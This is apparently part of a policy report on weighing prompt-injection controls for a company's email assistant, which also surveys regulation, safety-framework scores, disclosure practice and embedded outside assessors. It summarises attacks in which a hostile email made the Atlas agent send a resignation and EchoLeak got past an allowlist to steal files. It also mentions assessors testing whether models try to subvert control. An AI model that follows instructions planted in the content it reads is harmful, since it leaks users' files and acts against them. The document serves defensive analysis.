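A calculation with invented figures shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the mail assistant's company can afford one project this quarter. Criminals trick its employees out of passwords ten times a year, which costs $20,000 each time, and better login protection would halve the number of incidents, saving $100,000 a year. Another project would stop 90 percent of file thefts through the assistant, which cost $1 million each. The second project saves more if the company would otherwise suffer more than one such theft every nine years (0.11 a year), but nobody at the company knows whether the true rate is higher or lower.

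When the attack rate is unknown, other facts can determine whether the company should wait before installing a control. Waiting is reasonable if the company would notice the first attack, could undo the damage, and could install the control within days. It could wait to guard against the deletion of calendar events, provided that it keeps backups. The theft of a contract fails at least two of these conditions, since the company would probably not notice the theft and could not recall the copy.

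Severity alone does not justify early action, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe. The team should also have evidence that the attack is feasible on its own system. It has that evidence for hostile email, but not for the plot to poison the provider's training data.

### Demonstrations, budgets and losses

A common objection to early action is that striking demonstrations distort budgets. Researchers choose attacks that make good videos, and executives who watch them move money away from passwords, backups and software updates. Raff and colleagues give the example of medical scans, which researchers have shown they can manipulate to fool a model. Criminals who attack hospitals mostly use ransomware, which takes less effort and pays better, so a hospital that hardened its scan reader first would have spent its money on the wrong threat.

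A control is hardest to justify when it protects only against the attack shown in a demonstration. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a hostile email made the Atlas agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. A filter for fake resignations would waste money. A rule that the user must confirm every outgoing message would also protect against stolen documents, fraudulent payment requests and the agent's own mistakes, so it would be worth considering even without the demonstration. A team can test any proposed control by listing the other threats it would reduce and deciding whether those alone justify its cost.

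A demonstration can also give a company reason to correct a budget that was already wrong. A company that had spent nothing on its assistant's permissions because nobody had thought about them would be right to change its plans after EchoLeak.

Data on losses would be the best guide to which controls to fund. David C's account of SQL injection is encouraging but gives no figures for losses. He credits better defaults and methods for making the flaw rare in websites, and the remedy he describes removes the underlying condition instead of blocking known attacks. However, other changes over the same years may also have helped.

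Vendors' test results are more precise, but they measure how often attacks succeed rather than how much customers lose. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of a set of browser environments. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13.8 percent of attacks succeeded with the model alone and 1.9 percent with Anthropic's newest safeguards. Against Opus 4.5, the figures were 8.0 and 1.4 percent. Switching from Sonnet to Opus without safeguards cut successful attacks by about 42 percent, while adding the safeguards to Sonnet cut them by about 86 percent. A customer could reasonably conclude that the safeguards mattered more than the choice between these two models. But the customer's losses might fall by much less than 86 percent, because a persistent criminal can keep trying and one success may be enough to take everything of value.

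### The mail assistant's controls

The mail assistant has all three of Willison's features, so its team has decided to act. To compare controls, the team needs a rough estimate of each one's cost. Suppose that 200 employees each make ten requests a day, 250 days a year, for a total of 500,000 requests a year, and that each failed request wastes $10 of someone's time.

CaMeL's completion rate on benchmark tasks was seven percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's. If the assistant's completion rate fell by as much, 35,000 more requests would fail each year, costing $350,000. At $1 million per theft, CaMeL would have to prevent about one theft every three years to pay for itself. If 2 percent of requests need a web link, switching off link loading would cost $100,000 a year, so it would have to prevent one theft every ten years.

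The list of approved websites looks cheaper still, at only $10,000 a year in failed requests if it preserves nine in ten of the useful links. The better choice depends on how many thefts the list stops. If it stops nine in ten thefts, switching off links is worth the extra $90,000 a year only if the company would otherwise suffer at least about one theft a year. If it stops only half, switching off links is worth it at one theft every five or six years. EchoLeak got past a similar list, so the team switches off link loading while it tests its own list. Doing so for two months costs about $15,000 more than using the list, which is a modest price for not depending on an untested control.

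The table sets out the team's choices for each claim in its threat-model entry.

| Claim | Evidence so far | Chosen control | Finding that would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility: text in an email can redirect a model with these tools | Demonstrations on several vendors' products | Limits on tools that still work if the model obeys hostile text | A model design that reliably separates instructions from data |
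| Feasibility: a stranger who can only send mail could steal files from this assistant | All three of Willison's features are present | No link loading, and answers in plain text without images or clickable links | Another way out, or a successful test of the approved list |
| Attempt: someone will try within twelve months | Mostly crude injections on public web pages, and almost no data on email | A log of what the assistant reads and every action it attempts | Hostile emails in the log, which would justify costlier controls sooner |
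| Harm: a theft would cost about $1 million | A rough estimate without a file inventory | No contracts in the assistant's search for employees who do not need them | An inventory that shows much more or less exposure |
| Mitigation: the approved list stops nine in ten thefts | No adaptive test yet | The list stays out of use until it passes one | At most 2 percent of hostile emails obtain a file with the list, when at least 20 percent do without it |

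The first changes should be to how links load and how answers are displayed, because a stranger can already reach the assistant, the damage would be permanent, and the work takes an afternoon. The log comes next, and David C recommends recording failed actions as well as successful ones, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures may reveal them. The file inventory will take longer, but the team can begin with the finance director and other employees who can open the most contracts.

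If the list passes its test and link loading returns, the team should also adopt the rule that the assistant's privileges drop to those of the sender. The assistant then could not search internal files while reading a stranger's email unless the employee approved the search. Employees would find this annoying when they want to answer a client with material from the files. If the log showed that they approved every request without reading it, the team would have to stop counting approval as a control.

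The team does not train a hardened model of its own, because it rents the model and can choose a more resistant one when the contract is up for renewal. It accepts a mail filter if the provider includes one, but does not count the filter as protection against theft.

None of these choices stops a hostile email from producing a false summary. For payments and changes to bank details, the company can require employees to read the original message and confirm the request by phone. If managers will not accept false summaries in other work, the remaining option is to keep the assistant from reading outside email.

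## What standards and laws ask for, and who can check the evidence

So far the mail assistant's team has been the only judge of its own evidence. A law, a standard or a customer's contract could require the team to show that evidence to others. The team also relies on evidence from its model provider that it cannot check.

Evidence requirements come in two kinds. A process requirement is something a company must do, such as test its assistant against hostile emails before launch. A result requirement is a limit the system must meet, for example that it releases a file in response to no more than 2 percent of hostile emails. A company can meet a process requirement even if its product fails the test badly, as long as it ran the test and kept the records.

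### What each instrument requires

| Instrument | Who supplies the evidence | What it asks for | Kind of requirement | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Result, but without a number | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | A risk framework, model evaluations, and reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable | Both, with a limit the developer proposes | Voluntary, but one way to comply with binding duties |
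| California's SB-53 | Large frontier developers | A published risk framework, and conduct that matches it | Mostly process | Yes |
| ETSI baseline for AI security (EN 304 223) | Developers and operators of AI systems | Threat analysis, security tests before release, a disclosure policy | Process | No |
| NIST control overlays | Organizations that use NIST's catalogue of security controls | Controls suited to particular uses of AI | Process | No, for private companies |
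| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Any organization | Priorities for managing AI-related security risks | Process | No |

Article 15 comes closest to regulating the attacks on the mail assistant. It requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the systems behave, and it mentions data poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't name prompt injection, although the general duty should cover it. The security measures have to be "appropriate" to the circumstances and the risks, so a company and a regulator could disagree about whether a system with a 2 percent theft rate complies.

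The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a page by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by EU safety legislation.

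The mail assistant is probably not a high-risk system, because searching mail and files is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Filtering job applications is on the list, so the assistant could become high-risk if the personnel department used it for that. Even then, the company would assess its own conformity, since the Act requires an outside body to do this for only a few kinds of stand-alone system.

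A company in that position would also struggle to collect the evidence. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with an Italian bank on the case of a recruitment system that uses another company's language model. The provider of the finished system must meet Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, documentation, records, human oversight and security. The model's developer holds much of the information needed to do so. The Act obliges the developer to share some of it, but Punzi and colleagues expect gaps to remain. The provider can test how its product handles a hostile application letter, for instance, but can't inspect the model's training data for poisoning. Its best protection is probably a contract that requires the developer to announce model changes and to supply attack success rates with the number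 of attempts.

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies to the developer of the rented model. Its safety and security chapter covers models that could pose very large-scale risks. A developer that signs the code has to give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing those risks and justify its decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. This is a result requirement, but the developer writes the first version of the limit on acceptable risk.

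SB-53 has a similar weakness. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, so a company can limit its exposure to these fines by making few commitments.

The ETSI standard grew out of a British code of practice and is the most useful of these documents for a team that wants a checklist. Under it, developers and operators should analyse AI-specific threats, repeat the analysis when the system changes, and test before release. NIST's two documents are less settled. NIST proposed the overlays in August 2025 and issued the Cyber AI Profile as a preliminary draft that December. Any customer can make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into a contract, but none of these documents sets a limit on successful attacks that would rule out an assistant that discloses a file in response to 8 percent of hostile emails.

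### Twelve companies' promises about proof

The nonprofit SaferAI examined how far developers' own frameworks fill this gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. A score of 0 percent means the framework does not mention the subject, 25 percent means partial coverage, 50 percent means moderate coverage, and 100 percent means coverage to the highest possible standard.

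Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The criteria on proof had some of the lowest scores.

| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that security against model theft is sufficient | 50% (Amazon) | Eight companies at 10% or below |
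| Outside verification of that security | 25% (Anthropic, OpenAI) | No other company described a substantive process |
| Proof that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | 25% (six companies) | The other six scored lower |
| Outside verification of those safeguards | 25% (OpenAI, G42) | Anthropic at 10% |
| A measurable threshold for those safeguards | 10% | No company gave one |
| A commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% | All 12 companies at 0% |

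Amazon scored 50 percent partly because it used formal methods to verify some of its security measures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 25 percent because they tested their measures but did not prove in advance that the measures would meet their own thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI also reserved the right to judge their safeguards partly against what competitors do, so a competitor's carelessness can raise the level of risk they accept.

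Stelling and colleagues suggest a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent as an example of a measurable threshold. That would be an improvement on the usual terms, "meaningful" and "severe". But the rate would still mean very little without the number of attempts per goal and a rule for what counts as a success, and a company could meet the threshold by hiring weak attackers.

The scores have several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They are based on written commitments, so a company can score badly because its strong safeguards are unpublished, or score well on promises it then ignores. xAI, for example, had committed to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A company also gets credit for having a threshold, even one that is far too lenient. The ranking depends on which documents are assessed. Meta came out slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here,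 but AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety practices, put Google DeepMind well ahead. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that SaferAI had scored, so its 34 percent is out of date. The frameworks are about catastrophes such as biological weapons, so a customer worried about stolen contracts would find little in them even if every company scored 100 percent. The low scores show only that in 2025 the public could not have used these documents to find out whether the safeguards work.

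### How outsiders' findings enter the record

Much of the public evidence about deployed systems comes from people who don't work for the vendor. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, the vendor reproduces and fixes it, and then one or both publish. The flaw may receive a CVE identifier, and a bounty programme may pay for the report if its rules cover that product and kind of flaw.

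Vendors have considerable control over when a flaw is made public, but so do finders. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other organizations' software, sets no strict publication date. OpenAI may publish, for instance, with the vendor's permission or when there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw. In certain circumstances it may also inform bodies such as CISA without the vendor's consent. This is sensible, because a vendor who ignores a report shouldn't be able to keep the flaw secret forever.

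Flaws in AI services fit this system badly, first because they can be hard to reproduce. If an attack is unreliable, a vendor's analyst who tries it only a few times may see only failures and close the report. Researchers should therefore state how often the attack worked, and vendors should agree to try it a set number of times before rejecting the report.

It is also unclear whom to warn. If the weakness is in a model, the researcher would have to warn the developer and every company that has built a product on that model, and nobody has a complete list of those companies. CVE identifiers mostly cover flaws in particular products, so a single weakness in a model could get dozens of them or none. Publication deadlines put pressure on a vendor to release a fix, but if the vendor regards the flaw as a limitation of the architecture, as GitHub did with its coding agent, the deadline may only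 determine when attackers learn about it.

Security bounties often exclude jailbreaks and harmful answers, or send them to a separate programme. A false summary of an email could qualify for neither programme, although it may be the most likely harm to the mail assistant's users.

Researchers also need to know that they won't be punished. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. Many companies with bounty programmes promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, but the promise covers only certain products and methods. Terms of service can also discourage tests of commercial products, as they did for *Silent Egress*. Public evidence therefore probably over-represents products whose owners welcome tests, and those may not be the weakest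 products.

### Assessors inside the companies

Someone with access only to the public product cannot see training runs, internal logs or the developer's unpublished tests. Since 2025, developers have given a few outside organizations deeper access, on increasingly generous terms.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included excerpts from its contracts at the time, which required assessors to get written approval before publishing and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, worked under comparable limits when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review. But because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

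In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor and company | Scope | Right to publish, and its limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and incidents, with six staff | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in categories set in advance |
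| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control during training, tests and internal use, with six staff for four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second test of its monitoring planned | OpenAI's general terms, which allow redactions and requests for delay |
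| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks from early December | Transluce controls the text but can publish nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advice to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

The Anthropic arrangement gives the assessor more freedom. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes its terms. METR's staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Material that can be redacted includes customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

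OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as an essential condition.

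Apollo also can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, an unusual rule quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects against rumours, but it could also keep out an engineer's informal warning that leads to the real problem.

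NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees about the access, and he describes Goodfire's part as close to contract work. The criticism of the access seems right, since Transluce itself confirms it. The programme still improves on the 2025 contracts, under which OpenAI could refuse to approve a whole publication.

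*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. For an exploitable flaw, this is ordinary coordinated disclosure. The delay is much harder to justify for a conclusion such as "the company's tests miss deception", because publishing it doesn't give outsiders an attack to copy.

This does little to help the mail assistant's team with its own entry, because the OpenAI assessments concentrate on how models behave during training and inside the company. A favourable report would be a reason to trust the provider's other statements, but it would not show how often a stranger's email can redirect a customer's product.

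### Verification and the risk of helping attackers

The first large test of these arrangements came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader category than those it had described in October.

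A committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's findings, including that its models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. She accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

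Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's disclosure that the redactions mattered still helps readers judge how much trust the report requires. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR could say that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing, so that report requires less trust.

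Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement, and that talk of auditing is premature because companies rarely make structured claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Anthropic replies in effect that some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. These reasons deserve different weight. Anthropic said it made the November redactions because the material could accelerate other AI developers. That may be a real danger, but it is unrelated to protecting users from an attack, and a company could use the same reason to hide almost anything about how it works.

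Where secrecy does protect users, it usually needs to cover only a small part of the evidence.

| Evidence | Who should see it, and when |
|---|---|
| Date, model version, enabled tools, attacker's access, attempts, successes and grading rule | Everyone, as soon as the vendor has dealt with any urgent flaw |
| The route of an attack and the condition that made it possible | Everyone, after a fix or an agreed deadline |
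| Attack text that still works, secret keys and exact filter settings | The vendor and a trusted checker |
| Customer data and logs that contain it | A checker with legal authority, and only where necessary |

Publishing success rates carries some risk, because it shows attackers which product is weakest. But attackers can find that out by trying the products, while most customers can't run the tests themselves. Publishing attack text is riskier, because one example can let someone copy in an afternoon what took months to develop. A checker can confirm the number of successful attacks without releasing the text.

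Preferably, someone outside the company should check the evidence. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them but is part of the organization under assessment. The EU's AI Office is closer to an outside checker, because it receives developers' frameworks under the Code of Practice and can enforce the duties behind them.

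The mail assistant's company could tell its customers that, with link loading switched off, testers who could only send email tried 400 times in August to obtain a file and never succeeded (these figures are also invented). Publishing this wouldn't help an attacker. If the company turns link loading back on, it might reasonably keep its list of approved websites private, since an attacker could search the list for a site that passes data on. Its testers should still have the list, so that the published result doesn't depend on it staying secret.
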